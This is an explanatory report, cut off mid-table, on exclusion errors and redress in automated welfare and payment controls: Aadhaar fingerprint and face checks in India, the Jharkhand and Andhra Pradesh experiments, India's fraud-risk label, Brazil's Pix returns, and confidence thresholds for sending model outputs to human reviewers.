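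A false match occurs when the matcher accepts two different people as one, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two samples from the same person. A false non-match becomes an exclusion error only if the service then refuses the customer. If the shopkeeper accepts another document, the customer is delayed by a few minutes.

Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 10,000 and wrongly rejects 2 percent of genuine customers. A higher threshold might cut wrong acceptances to 1 in a million but raise wrong rejections to 5 percent. A ration shop would gain little from this change. Aadhaar compares each person with only one record, as *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) explains, so a thief must pick a particular person's number and then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. A police search through all 1.34 billion Aadhaar records, which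 the system does not support, would need the higher threshold, because the lower one would return about 134,000 wrong people.

### How a small failure rate becomes many refusals

India had 205 million digitised ration cards in 2026, according to a parliamentary committee's report summarised in *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (Joseph, 2026). If each household tries to collect grain once a month and 2 percent still fail the identity check after all retries, shops would turn away 4.1 million households a month, or about 16 million people at roughly four to a card.

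The effect also depends on whether the same households fail each time. At a monthly failure rate of 2 percent, if failures were random, about 44 million households would miss at least one month's grain in a year, and very few would miss several. If the same households always failed, 4.1 million would get nothing all year. Failures caused by worn fingertips are closer to the second case, and the committee found that they recur among elderly people and manual labourers.

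Household size also affects how often the check fails, because any member on the card can usually give the fingerprint. If each person has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, a widow living alone fails once in ten visits, while a family of four fails about once in 10,000.

### The Jharkhand experiment

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the introduction of fingerprint checks in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The state government agreed to randomise the order of the rollout across 132 subdistricts with 15.1 million beneficiaries. Ration shops in 87 subdistricts began using the checks in 2016, while the other 45 kept the old procedure for several months as the control group.

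The researchers measured leakage, meaning grain that the government sends out but entitled households don't receive. They compared official records of the grain supplied with household surveys of the grain received. The checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage, and they raised the average household's cost of collecting grain, in time and money, by about 7 rupees a month, or roughly a sixth.

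The harm was greater for households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the rollout, about a quarter of the total. The value of the grain they received fell by 10 percent on average. If shops had turned all of these households away, the fall would have been close to 100 percent. Many must have linked a number in time or found a shopkeeper who served them anyway, so the check was less strict in practice than on paper. The average does not show whether most of these households lost a little or a few lost everything.

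A fingerprint check can prevent identity fraud, where a dealer or a stranger collects grain in someone else's name, but not quantity fraud, where a customer authenticates for 20 kilograms and the dealer hands over 18. A 2017 survey of 900 Jharkhand households by the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues found that the checks had not reduced quantity fraud and had caused serious exclusion, particularly among vulnerable people such as widows and the elderly. If most of the state's leakage was quantity fraud, the experiment's result is unsurprising.

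This harm came from a fixed rule that required a match before a sale and from gaps in the records linking Aadhaar numbers to ration cards, and none of it depended on machine learning.

### When the records set the grain supply

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop, a practice the researchers call reconciliation. If a shop had received 1,000 kilograms and its machine showed sales of 800, the state assumed the dealer still had 200 and sent 200 kilograms less the next month.

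Leakage now fell substantially, but so did the amount of grain households received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between a fifth and a third of the cut in supply reduced legitimate beneficiaries' rations, and that the rest reduced leakage. At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits.

Reconciliation could harm people whose fingerprints worked. The 200 kilograms missing from the record might have been stolen, but the dealer might also have sold some of it to customers whose fingerprints failed or while the machine was offline. Either way, the dealer no longer had the grain, and a dealer who received too little for the next month had to turn customers away or give everyone less. Deductions were larger in the areas that had adopted the machines first, because discrepancies had accumulated there for longer. The state suspended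 the policy after a few months.

The evidence on reconciliation is weaker than the evidence on the fingerprint checks because the state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once. The estimates therefore compare periods before and after July 2017, and something else could have changed in the meantime. Drèze and colleagues made this point in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, objecting that public summaries of the study gave the impression of experimental evidence that the checks had reduced leakage. The original researchers defended their interpretation. Neither side disputes that the randomised part of the study found no reduction in leakage.

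### Andhra Pradesh's smartcards

An earlier experiment by the same economists had much better results. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) evaluated biometric smartcards for people receiving pensions or wages from a public employment programme in the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state randomised the rollout across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Payments became faster and more predictable, and workers spent about 20 minutes less collecting each one. Leakage in the employment programme fell by roughly 40 percent, with no measurable loss of access.

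Andhra Pradesh did not require a successful match for payment. Agents could manually pay people who had no card or whose fingerprints failed. Two years after the rollout began, only about half of the payments in the treatment areas were biometrically authenticated.

It is tempting to credit the override with the whole difference, but the programmes differed in other ways.

| | Jharkhand | Andhra Pradesh |
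|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Subsidised grain | Wages and pensions |
| What the reform changed | Added a fingerprint check at the same shop | Added a fingerprint check and new payment agents, usually in the village |
| Where the match took place | Mostly online, against the central Aadhaar database | On a local device, using the smartcard |
| If the match failed | Rules required another accepted form of authentication | Agent could pay by hand |
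| Leakage | No measurable change until reconciliation | Fell |
| Access | Worse for households without a linked number | No measurable harm |

The new payment agents probably account for much of the time saved, since workers no longer had to travel as far. They may also explain part of the fall in leakage, because they replaced the officials who had handled the money. In Jharkhand, by contrast, the same dealer weighed the grain before and after the reform.

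The override is a better explanation for the difference in access. Jharkhand's losses were concentrated among households that could not meet the new requirement, and an Andhra agent could have paid such households by hand. But neither state randomised the override, so nobody can say how much of the gap it would have closed. To find out, a government would have to install the same machines everywhere and allow manual sales in a random half of the shops.

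In the Andhra experiment, leakage fell even though half of the payments went through without a match. This answers the common objection that any manual exception will let the old fraud back in. One possible reason for the fall is that an official who invented names now had to explain why those people never used a card, but the experiment did not test this.

### What Aadhaar's failure figures count

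India's official figures suggest that failed matches are common, although they don't show how many people were refused service. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), a written answer to Parliament, reports that 93.8 percent of biometric transactions matched in 2013, 90.9 percent in 2015 and 93.5 percent in early 2018. A 2012 trial had put accuracy at 98 percent for fingerprints and 99 percent for iris scans.

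The ministry argued that a "no" response "does not amount to failed authentication", since the person might be an impostor or might have entered a wrong number. That is a fair point about the matcher, but a "no" can also mean that a genuine customer placed a finger badly, a cause the ministry itself lists. The transaction record does not distinguish impostors from genuine customers. Telling them apart would require visiting a sample of the people who received a "no" and finding out who they were.

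Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reports that UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court in 2018 that the success rate for government services had fallen to 88 percent, from 96.4 percent in 2013, while the rate for private services had improved. Welfare recipients are more likely than bank customers to be old or to work with their hands, which could partly explain the lower rate for government services.

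The statistics also count transactions rather than people. Someone who fails three times and then succeeds has a success rate of 25 percent but still receives the grain, while someone who fails once and gives up adds only one failure to the national total. The share of customers refused could therefore be far below 12 percent, and those who give up after one attempt barely affect the statistics.

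Surveys come closer to counting refusals. In its State of Aadhaar report for 2017–18, the research organisation IDinsight estimated that 2.2 percent of ration beneficiaries in rural Rajasthan went without grain in a given month for reasons related to Aadhaar. Other problems, such as shops with no stock, excluded a further 6.5 percent.

The CAG, India's national auditor, found that UIDAI had no system for analysing the causes of authentication errors. It also found that 73 percent of about 30 million biometric updates in one year were voluntary and paid for by residents, which it took as a sign that the original enrolments were of poor quality. The ministry said in 2022 that it had accepted the audit's recommendations.

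The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) confirms that UIDAI still does not record why a service requested a check. This protects privacy, since a central record of purposes would show who collects a widow's pension or visits a clinic. But it also means that when a check fails, UIDAI cannot tell whether a ration depended on it. Only the more than 3,100 benefit schemes that use Aadhaar could count the refusals, and each would have to count its own.

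### Exceptions on paper and at the counter

As written, Indian law does not allow an office to refuse a benefit because a fingerprint check failed. According to the Ministry of Electronics & IT, the Aadhaar Act of 2016 requires alternative means of identification in such cases. Regulations make the service that requests the check responsible for providing a backup.

UIDAI's *Denial of Entitlement to Beneficiaries on Aadhaar Authentication* (2018) describes two circulars from late 2017 that added detail to the procedure. UIDAI issued the first in October, after reports that ration shops had turned people away. The Quint reports that this circular allowed any family member to authenticate for a household's grain, but that an earlier food ministry notification had made Aadhaar mandatory, which left shops with conflicting instructions. The Cabinet Secretariat issued the second in December, covering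 people who had no Aadhaar number or whose authentication failed.

The process usually starts with an iris or face scan in place of the fingerprint. If that fails, the person can use a one-time code sent to a registered phone. If there is no working phone, the official can accept a printed Aadhaar letter and check its QR code. Staff were also to record exceptional cases in a separate register.

An official quoted in Business Standard's *Govt to sort out Aadhaar glitches* said that senior colleagues would review the register "in order to prevent leakages" and that ministries should punish staff if beneficiaries did not receive their benefits. A cautious shopkeeper, like the bank's fraud analyst, may therefore find it safer to refuse, because each entry in the register invites suspicion, while a refusal brings punishment only if the customer complains.

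Iris scanners help only where a shop has one, and a one-time code helps only someone who has the registered phone at hand.

No national count shows how often shops use any of these procedures, but there are signs that many shops lack them. In July 2026, almost nine years after the first circular, the parliamentary committee was still recommending "alternate authentication modes" and reliable offline operation for shops with poor connections. Joy's *Parliament panel urges UIDAI to review data security breach* reports that a year earlier another committee was concerned that biometric discrepancies were causing officials to deny benefits.

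### The case for the savings

The government mainly argues that weak identity checks let people steal from the poor. Before Aadhaar, a dealer could keep a dead man on the rolls for years and sell his grain, and one family could hold several cards. The parliamentary committee notes that authorities removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, which it says improved targeting of the subsidy. It lists another 29 million suspect beneficiaries, including 3 million duplicates, 3.4 million people recorded as dead and 560,000 supposedly over 100.

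Some of this is surely real fraud or waste. Besides the financial loss, a false entry can take a place that a hungry household needs, because national law caps the number of people in the programme. The committee found that about 7.9 million more people could join under the cap, and recommended that authorities look for eligible households left out.

A cancelled card doesn't prove that the government stopped a theft. The largest group of suspect cards is the 22 million that are inactive. A card can be inactive because its owner never existed, but also because the owner moved away or stopped coming after several failed fingerprint checks. When Muralidharan and colleagues traced a sample of cancelled cards in Jharkhand, most belonged to real households. Faulty record linkage can also cause cancellations without any biometric check, as it did in Telangana.

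Spending figures have the same weakness, since a wrongful refusal saves the government as much as a stopped theft. To estimate the true benefit, the government would need to know what share of the refused claims were fraudulent. It should also subtract the harm to entitled households that were refused, as in the benefits office's calculation. The Jharkhand study is valuable largely because it divided the fall in supply between fraud and wrongful refusals.

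### Face checks for nutrition rations

Face authentication has spread quickly because it needs only a phone with a camera. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Sets New Benchmark* (2025) reports that total transactions doubled from one billion to two billion in the six months to August 2025. Machine-learning components now refuse some of the people fingerprint scanners used to refuse.

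The most contentious use of these checks is in India's nutrition programme for mothers and young children. Village childcare centres called anganwadis distribute the programme's take-home rations, and their staff record the work in an app called Poshan Tracker. The government piloted face recognition in August 2024, made it optional nationwide that December, and required it from 1 July 2025. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that an update to the app enforced the requirement.

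The Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) says the purpose is to give the benefit only to the intended person. It also says that the app replaced eleven paper registers and that the programme previously had no way to authenticate beneficiaries.

A woman first registers with a one-time code and a live image of her face, which the system compares with her Aadhaar record. A minister told Parliament that a beneficiary needs to do this only once in her life. Staff must then scan her face before each distribution, according to South First's *In Karnataka anganwadis, facial recognition tech is disrupting ration delivery* (2025). A failure at registration can block every later ration, while a failed scan at a distribution blocks only that one, though it may recur if her face keeps changing.

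Rizwan (2026) interviewed more than 15 anganwadi workers in three states for *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*. One woman in Bihar had gone four months without rations during her pregnancy because her face no longer matched a photograph taken before her marriage. She was anaemic, and her doctor had told her to eat more protein. She twice travelled four kilometres to update the photograph, and both times officials told her the server was down. In Jharkhand, a new mother's photograph was eight years old, and the phone that received her codes was in Delhi with her husband.

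These interviews show how the check can fail, but not how often. The article reports that 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through face recognition by the end of 2025. The other 41 percent includes people who had not yet tried, who got food some other way, or whose centre had no food to give, so these figures do not support the article's conclusion that the system had locked out nearly half. Some centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months.

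The article also attributes the refusals to Google's software, which is doubtful. A researcher found Google's ML Kit in the app, but that library detects whether a picture contains a face, and Google says it cannot recognise individuals. Some other component must compare the woman with her photograph. The government has not published that component's accuracy for pregnant women or the number of frauds it has prevented.

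Workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted the dashboard to show 100 percent completion and instructed them to remove women who repeatedly failed, then register others who could pass. This would make the match rate misleading. If 8 of a centre's 100 women fail, the rate is 92 percent. If the worker replaces those eight, the rate rises to 100 percent, but they no longer receive food. One supervisor's message also warned that future supplies would depend on the number of people authenticated by face. This is essentially the same as Jharkhand's reconciliation, and it could penalise a centre for feeding someone the app had rejected. One worker was told to remove at least four children because of failed checks linked to their mothers, but she shared out her remaining allocation and kept feeding them.

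The ministry has added several fallbacks. Face matching can work offline, which helps when the network is down but not when the face has changed. A woman who can't come to the centre can nominate someone to collect for her. Since February 2026, pregnant and breastfeeding women have been able to register with another document, such as a voter card, if a supervisor approves it. This is the closest of the three to a manual override, but Rizwan reports that it still leaves the face scan in place.

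South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports, from figures given to Parliament, that the match rate had reached 97.87 percent by June 2026. The remaining 2.13 percent was 932,322 people. Rates ranged from 99.94 percent in Karnataka to 74.99 percent in Arunachal Pradesh, a mountainous state in the north-east. There were 43.7 million eligible people, 3.6 million fewer than in the December figures. Different definitions, or beneficiaries leaving as children grow up, may explain the drop, but so could removals after failed scans.

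Two members of Parliament asked how many people received their food late or not at all because of the checks. The ministry replied with the match rate and a list of its support measures, but gave no figures for late or missed food. One of the members, Mansoor Ali Khan, said he would ask again in the next session.

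## Operating evidence on payment fraud controls that block and freeze

Since May 2025, India's Department of Telecommunications has supplied banks with a risk label, the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, that can stop a payment. It rates suspicious mobile numbers as medium, high or very high risk of involvement in financial fraud. Brazil's return mechanism for Pix usually starts after a payment, when a customer reports a fraud, and blocks money in the accounts it may have reached. Official sources on the two controls give figures for money saved or recovered, but not for how many honest people were wrongly blocked.

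### From a risk label to a refused payment

The department bases the label on public reports of suspicious calls and messages, complaints to a national cybercrime portal, and intelligence from telecom operators and banks, according to Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026), which carries an official release. The release does not specify whether a learned model or fixed rules combine this information.

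Banks and payment apps receive the label through a government data platform. In June 2025, the Reserve Bank of India advised all banks to build the label into their systems, according to The Week's *RBI advises banks to integrate DoT's financial fraud technology* (2025). The institutions already using it include the payment apps PhonePe and Paytm and four banks, according to SCC Online's *Financial Fraud Risk Indicator*. Each institution chooses its own response. Responses include alerts, warnings, delays and refusals, according to Press Information Bureau's *Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya Scindia highlights measures undertaken through Digital Intelligence Platform* (2026), which summarizes a minister's reply to Parliament.

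Suppose a mother is paying a tutor 6,000 rupees, and his phone number has a very-high-risk label because a fraudster used the number before he did. If her app shows a warning, the label is advisory and she decides whether to pay. If her bank's software refuses every payment to a very-high-risk number, the label alone determines the outcome. The department did not choose to refuse this payment, and nobody at the bank looked at it.

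| Step | Who decides | Role of the label | What the payer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department labels the number | The department | None until an institution uses it | Nothing |
| Bank adds the label to its fraud checks | The bank, for all customers at once | Set by the bank's rule | Nothing |
| Warning | The payer | Advisory | That the number may be risky |
| Delay | Bank staff or software | Advisory if staff review the case, otherwise decisional | Not specified in the release or the reply |
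| Refusal | Software, under the bank's rule | Decisional and enforcing | That the payment failed; neither document mentions a duty to give the reason |

The tutor learns even less than the mother, and may discover the problem only when several parents tell him that their payments have failed. Vixio's *India Launches 'Financial Fraud Risk Indicator' To Tackle UPI Scams* warned that users might not be able to see their ratings or appeal them. The September 2026 release describes the check as "running silently in the background" and tells citizens how to report other people's numbers, but gives no procedure for challenging a label on their own.

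A wrong label might also reinforce itself. Institutions report to the department the action they took and any other numbers they suspect. If a bank reports the tutor's number because of the label, and the department treats that report as new evidence, his rating could stay high without any new sign of fraud. The minister did not explain in the reply whether the department guards against this.

The department is extending the label beyond payments. In April 2026 it agreed to share the label with India's securities regulator (Press Information Bureau, 2026), and it is extending the system to insurers and pension providers. Insurers are to use the label when they issue policies and process claims, so a tutor who has lost some fees could later have an insurance claim treated as suspicious too.

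### What the savings figures count

Governance Now reports that the label had helped prevent suspected fraud losses of 50.4 billion rupees by August 2026, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier. The department attributes the growth to wider use by banks and payment platforms. According to the minister's reply, the institutions themselves supplied an earlier total of 14 billion, based on payments they had declined and alerts they had given customers.

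If nobody checks afterwards whether a refused payment was fraudulent, the mother's 6,000-rupee payment to the tutor could count as a fraud prevented. It might count three times if she tries three times.

Comparing the savings with reported losses gives another reason for caution. Business Today's *Digital payment frauds* (2026) puts reported digital payment fraud at 35.9 billion rupees between the 2021–22 financial year and September 2025. The department's savings figure for 15 months is about 40 percent larger than these losses over four and a half years. The savings could still be real, because the figures may cover different kinds of fraud and many victims never report a loss. But the total needs an explanation of how each institution calculates its share.

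Even an accurate rule can refuse mostly honest payments, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its rule stops 600 of the frauds and wrongly stops one in every 1,000 honest payments. The bank refuses about 10,600 payments a day, 94 percent of them honest. The rule might still be worthwhile if the frauds are large and most of the honest customers can pay another way. These numbers are invented, and India's real ones could be much better, but a figure for money saved is not enough to judge whether a rule is worthwhile.

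The department argues that its total understates the benefit because it leaves out the police work and distress that prevention avoids. That is reasonable, but the total also leaves out harms such as late rent or a lost sale when legitimate payments are refused.

### How Pix returns stolen money

Suppose a nurse in Recife pays 1,000 reais through Pix for a refrigerator that the seller, a fraudster, never had. The *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, the Brazilian central bank's guide for banks, sets out the return procedure that follows.

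The nurse first reports the fraud in her bank's app by selecting the payment and choosing the type of fraud, without having to speak to anyone. The payment must be no more than 80 days old. Her bank must open a case at once and may not weigh the merits or ask for a police report first. Banks must open 95 percent of cases within 30 minutes of the complaint.

The central bank's account directory traces where the money went and notifies the banks that received it. Each bank must immediately block the requested sum in its customer's account and tell the customer.

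The receiving banks then have seven days to assess whether their customers committed fraud. The guide does not specify that a person must do this. If a bank finds no fraud, it releases the money. If it finds fraud, it keeps the money blocked and the directory marks the customer as a fraudster. Meanwhile, the nurse's bank can ask her for documents, and it must cancel the case if it concludes there was no fraud.

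In the last step, the nurse's bank has 72 hours after the analysis to request the return of the money. If it doesn't, the case closes automatically and the receiving banks unblock the funds. Each receiving bank normally has six hours to pay, so the whole process can take about 11 days.

Until recently, banks could block money only in the first account that received it, and fraudsters usually move it on quickly. Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025) reports that the return mechanism recovered an average of 9.3 percent of the contested value in 2025. The presentation does not give the number of requests. The contested value also presumably includes some honest payments that banks were right not to return, so the rate is not exactly the share of stolen money recovered.

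The central bank's two main changes were to require banks to offer the complaint button in their apps from October 2025 and to introduce tracing beyond the first account in February 2026. Itabira Online reports that the new version is mandatory for every institution that operates Pix. In the central bank's illustration of the procedure, a victim loses 1,000 reais and the first account is already empty. Requests to accounts further along the chain recover 200, 0, 50 and 750 reais, so the victim gets everything back. New recovery figures are needed to show how often the procedure works.

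An algorithm selects which onward transfers to block, based on how likely each is to be part of the escape route. The presentation does not specify whether the algorithm learned from data. The settings listed in the presentation, such as a minimum amount and a time limit between transfers, are fixed parameters.

The central bank's presentation shows that, under the old rules, the recipient's bank already blocked the money before its analysis. The number of accounts a block could reach changed more than the order of these steps. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported instead that the authorities used to analyse a complaint before blocking an account and now block first.

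### When the recipient is honest

Suppose the fraudster spends 800 of the nurse's reais at a bicycle shop. The guide forbids taking money back from a third party who received it in good faith. But the bank blocks the money before establishing that the shop acted in good faith, so the shop could lose the use of its 800 reais for up to a week. Under the old rules, the block would have reached only the fraudster's account. Tracing therefore probably increases wrongful blocks as well as recoveries.

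Brazil limits the block to the requested sum, which cannot exceed the value of the transaction. This limit helps a shop with a large balance more than a poor household. If a cleaner has 300 reais and the notice is for 800, her bank must block all 300, and then the first 500 of any wages that arrive before the bank finishes its analysis. The block also takes priority over card bills and loan instalments she had arranged to pay from the account.

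The consequences are greater if her bank wrongly concludes that she took part in the fraud. It must then reject all Pix payments to and from her account. Since October 2025, the central bank has also automatically blocked the Pix key linked to the account. Other banks can see the fraud mark, and the guide recommends that they set their risk software to automatically block payments to customers with many such marks.

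She can contest the return for up to 80 days, a period that the central bank extended in September 2026. She must do so on the ground that she suspects the payer of fraud, and her bank may weigh the merits before it opens a case. The nurse's bank had no such discretion. Without this discretion, a real fraudster could answer every return with a complaint of his own and have the money blocked again. But an honest recipient has to persuade the same bank that has just decided she committed fraud. If it refuses, she can open a dispute against it and then go to court.

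Banks can also block an incoming payment for up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud under criteria they set themselves. The recipient must receive a notice and can return the full sum during the block. The payer can then use another method, which is useful for an urgent purchase if they are willing to try again.

### Complaints and freezes in India

Someone who has lost money to a fraudster can complain in a UPI app and escalate the case to the platform. They can also call a national helpline, 1930, or use the cybercrime portal. The government tells victims that the first hour matters most, because fraudsters can move the money through several banks within minutes.

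These routes suit a payer who can point to a particular transaction. The mislabelled tutor may not have one, because the payments he is missing never arrived. His complaint is about the telecommunications department's label, so a payment app could confirm that a transfer failed but could not correct the cause.

Account freezes are more severe than refusals. Governance Now's *How DoT’s Fraud Risk Indicator empowers stakeholders* (2025) reports that 34 banks, other financial institutions and UPI providers had frozen about one million accounts and payment wallets by August 2025. That count doesn't show how many freezes resulted from the risk label, how many holders got their accounts back, or how long the freezes lasted, which greatly affects how severe they were.

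In Brazil, a precautionary block ends after 72 hours unless the bank finds fraud, and a seven-day limit on analysis applies to blocks that follow a complaint. Account holders, including those in India, would need to know when a freeze ends, which sum it covers, and who can lift it early.

### Blocking first or paying first

Low recovery rates are the best argument for blocking suspicious payments before a person reviews them. Business Today reports that only 6.66 percent of the money involved in India's reported digital payment fraud was recovered, and Brazil's recovery rate of 9.3 percent is little better. A person has almost no time to examine an instant payment, and if the bank lets a fraudulent one through, the victim will probably never recover most of the money.

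A wrongly blocked account can leave a household without money for food or rent. Suppose a bank is unsure whether an incoming payment of 1,000 is stolen, and must either hold it for a week or release it. If it releases a stolen payment, the victim loses 1,000. Holding an honest payment costs 50 if the recipient is a shop with savings, but 2,000 if the recipient is a household that misses its rent as a result. To minimise the expected loss, the bank should hold the shop's payment if the probability of fraud is above about 5 percent, and the household's only if it is above about 67 percent.

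A shorter hold justifies blocking a payment at a lower probability of fraud. If a two-hour hold costs the household only 10, the bank should use one whenever the probability of fraud is above about 1 percent, provided someone can settle the case in that time. A bank with reviewers on duty at night can therefore block more readily than one whose customers have to wait until Monday.

The bank usually can't tell which customers would miss their rent. It could leave a fixed sum available in every blocked account, which would protect households without inquiring into their finances. People who lend their accounts to fraudsters could keep that sum too, so it would have to be small.

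To choose these thresholds sensibly, officials need figures on harm to honest users as well as on fraud.

| Control | Published figure | Figures needed to judge wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| India's risk label | 50.4 billion rupees of suspected fraud prevented by August 2026 | Honest payments refused; labels challenged and corrected |
| Indian account freezes | About one million accounts and wallets by August 2025 | Freezes lifted after review; time without access |
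| Pix returns | 9.3 percent of contested value recovered in 2025 | Requests received; blocks released after analysis; fraud marks cancelled |

Brazil could produce some of the missing figures easily. When a bank finishes its analysis, it records in the central directory whether it agrees that its customer committed fraud. A count of the disagreements would show how many blocks the banks later considered unfounded, though it would miss the cases that a bank judged wrongly. India would need a further step, because a payment that never went through leaves no completed fraud to investigate. A bank could ask a random sample of payers what their refused payments were for.

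### Redress as a condition of launch

Porteous proposes that no new system launch without a means of redress. He bases this partly on the example of online marketplaces, which built dispute resolution into their platforms because staff could not keep up with complaints by hand. Each new system would need a complaint channel, liability rules, an appeal process, a way to track cases, and published data on how long cases took and how they ended. Banks could still handle most complaints first and pass contested ones to a higher tier. Porteous suggests applying the requirement from 2027 and notes that the UN Safeguards Framework already treats effective remedy as a basic principle.

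He maintains that building redress in from the start costs less than adding it later, but gives no estimates. Brazil's experience partly supports him. The central bank took about 20 months, from June 2024 to February 2026, to design and introduce a tracing system that allows money to be returned from accounts beyond the first one that received it. Some of that work was probably unavoidable, because a designer working before launch could not have known exactly how fraudsters would split and move the money.

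Much of the cost is staff. If a system handles 500 million payments a day and one in 100,000 leads to a dispute that takes a person half an hour, it needs about 310 reviewers working eight-hour days. At one dispute in 10,000, it needs more than 3,100. Porteous wants donors to fund open-source case software, but that funding would not cover the reviewers' wages. He expects AI tools to help by sorting complaints and, in simple cases, recommending a remedy. That would save time, but complainants would then face a second automated component, with its own role and errors, before reaching a person.

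A new system starts with few users, so a small team might be enough to handle appeals at launch. A harder case is a poor country that would have to postpone cheap instant payments until it could afford an appeal process. Capping the size of early payments might let it start sooner by limiting what anyone could lose.

Making complaints easy can also help dishonest people. A Pix customer who has received a refrigerator can claim that it never came, and the seller's money will be blocked before anyone examines the claim. The guide excludes ordinary commercial disagreements and allows only one case per payment, but banks can apply the exclusion only after the block. The central bank clearly expects some abuse, because it has a procedure for reversing fraudulent returns. Porteous does not discuss false complaints. Penalties could deter them, but might also deter real victims who cannot prove what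 happened.

His demand for clear liability rules is sound, but clear rules do not guarantee compensation. Under Brazil's fairly detailed rules, a receiving bank that rejects a fraud notice becomes responsible for the money if there really was a fraud. If it accepts the notice and the account is empty, it does not have to repay the victim from its own funds. Neither does the payer's bank, as long as it followed the rules when it authorised the payment. The nurse could therefore complain within minutes and win her case, but not get her 1,000 reais back.

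These rules also give the receiving bank a reason to side against its own customer in a doubtful case, since rejecting the notice exposes it to a claim for the money. A customer who wrongly loses money can bring a dispute, which gives the bank a reason not to side against her. But the guide's liability rules cover only the money itself, so under the guide no one is liable for the cost of going a week without it.

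In India, the tutor would have trouble finding out who was responsible. The department could say that it only rated a number, as SCHUFA argued about its credit scores, and the bank could say that it relied on an official rating. Porteous proposes case numbers that work across systems, so that a complaint made to a bank could reach the department with its evidence attached. Someone at the department would still need the authority to remove the label, and every institution that had copied it would have to delete its copy.

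## Experiments on handing uncertain cases to people

Escalation corrects a mistake only if the system flags the case and the reviewer changes the outcome. For example, if a benefits office's model flags 60 percent of its errors and reviewers correct half of the flagged errors, 70 percent of all errors still reach claimants. Researchers have mostly studied flagging and reviewing separately, with different tasks and participants, so the two rates rarely come from the same system.

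### One threshold, eight set-ups

For *Beyond accuracy*, Louise Yorke of University College London had GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. Members of Parliament had put the questions to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008, and human coders had already assigned each to one of 21 topics, such as Law and Crime or Social Welfare. Nobody's benefits depend on these labels, but the British government is developing a tool to do similar work, extracting themes from consultation responses for policymakers.

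Yorke compared eight configurations that an office might reasonably choose. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, mentioned the historical period or the questioner's party, or asked the model to reason step by step. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the human coders, ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels from different configurations. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs. When Yorke later ran the default five times with the same settings, 5.4 percent of the questions changed label at least once.

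The experiment then flagged for escalation any answer with a score below 0.99. The default configuration flagged 36.0 percent of its answers, and the share across all eight configurations ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent. An office with 10,000 cases a day could therefore send reviewers anywhere from 90 to 4,100 of them under the same rule, depending on the configuration.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Yorke's program selected one position and used the highest probability among the valid topic codes there as the confidence score. This works reasonably well if the model answers at once. If it reasons first, the selected position may come before the final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in the label. Step-by-step reasoning produced the lowest share of flags, with scores close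 to 1 for almost every answer, including the wrong ones. Because those scores may come from the wrong position, they are not evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident. An office should check where its confidence score comes from before relying on a threshold. Yorke lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted, so it is hard to recalculate the scores from a better position.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer would have seen. Under the default, the model disagreed with the coders on about 365 questions, and the rule flagged about 240 of them. With step-by-step reasoning, the model disagreed on about 378, and the rule flagged about 6. Yorke observed no reviewers, so the correction rate used here, 70 percent of the wrong labels that reached them, is invented. At that rate, reviewers would fix 46 percent of all errors under the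 default and about 1 percent with reasoning. Under the default, they would also see about 190 correct labels and might change a few of them to wrong ones.

An office could instead send a case to a person whenever several configurations disagree. On the questions where all eight agreed, the default configuration's accuracy was 79.0 percent, compared with 69.6 percent overall. But this method would not have flagged the 191 questions on which all eight gave the same label and the coders chose another. The coders may sometimes have been wrong. They put a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under Law and Crime, while three configurations chose Social Welfare, and both labels are defensible.

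### The same kind of cut-off on other tasks

A 0.99 confidence threshold worked much better on handwritten Bengali land records. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026), a model transcribes each page. Staff review every page, but they give a full review only to those where the model's confidence in any field is below 0.99. Of all the wrong pages, 97.2 percent went to full review. Of the 2,702 pages that passed the threshold, 19 were wrong.

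The threshold saved less work on a second task, which included the owners' details. These details met the 0.99 threshold on only 0.6 percent of pages, so staff fully reviewed nearly every record and checked the names against national identity records. The model still saved them some typing. This fallback is cautious, but it requires enough staff to review almost everything.

The researchers also looked for a lower threshold that would let more pages through. On a validation sample, a threshold of 0.965 reached 99 percent accuracy. On the test pages, 70.2 percent passed this threshold, and accuracy on those pages was 98.7 percent. The shortfall is small and could be due to chance, but accuracy varied between villages, so a threshold that suits one village's records may be too low for another's.

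*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) applied a single threshold to three tasks performed by Jev, a model that assesses answers in several languages. The table compares the results with those for the parliamentary questions and the land records.

| Task | Threshold | Answers that passed | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary questions, default | 0.99 | 64.0% | 83.6% |
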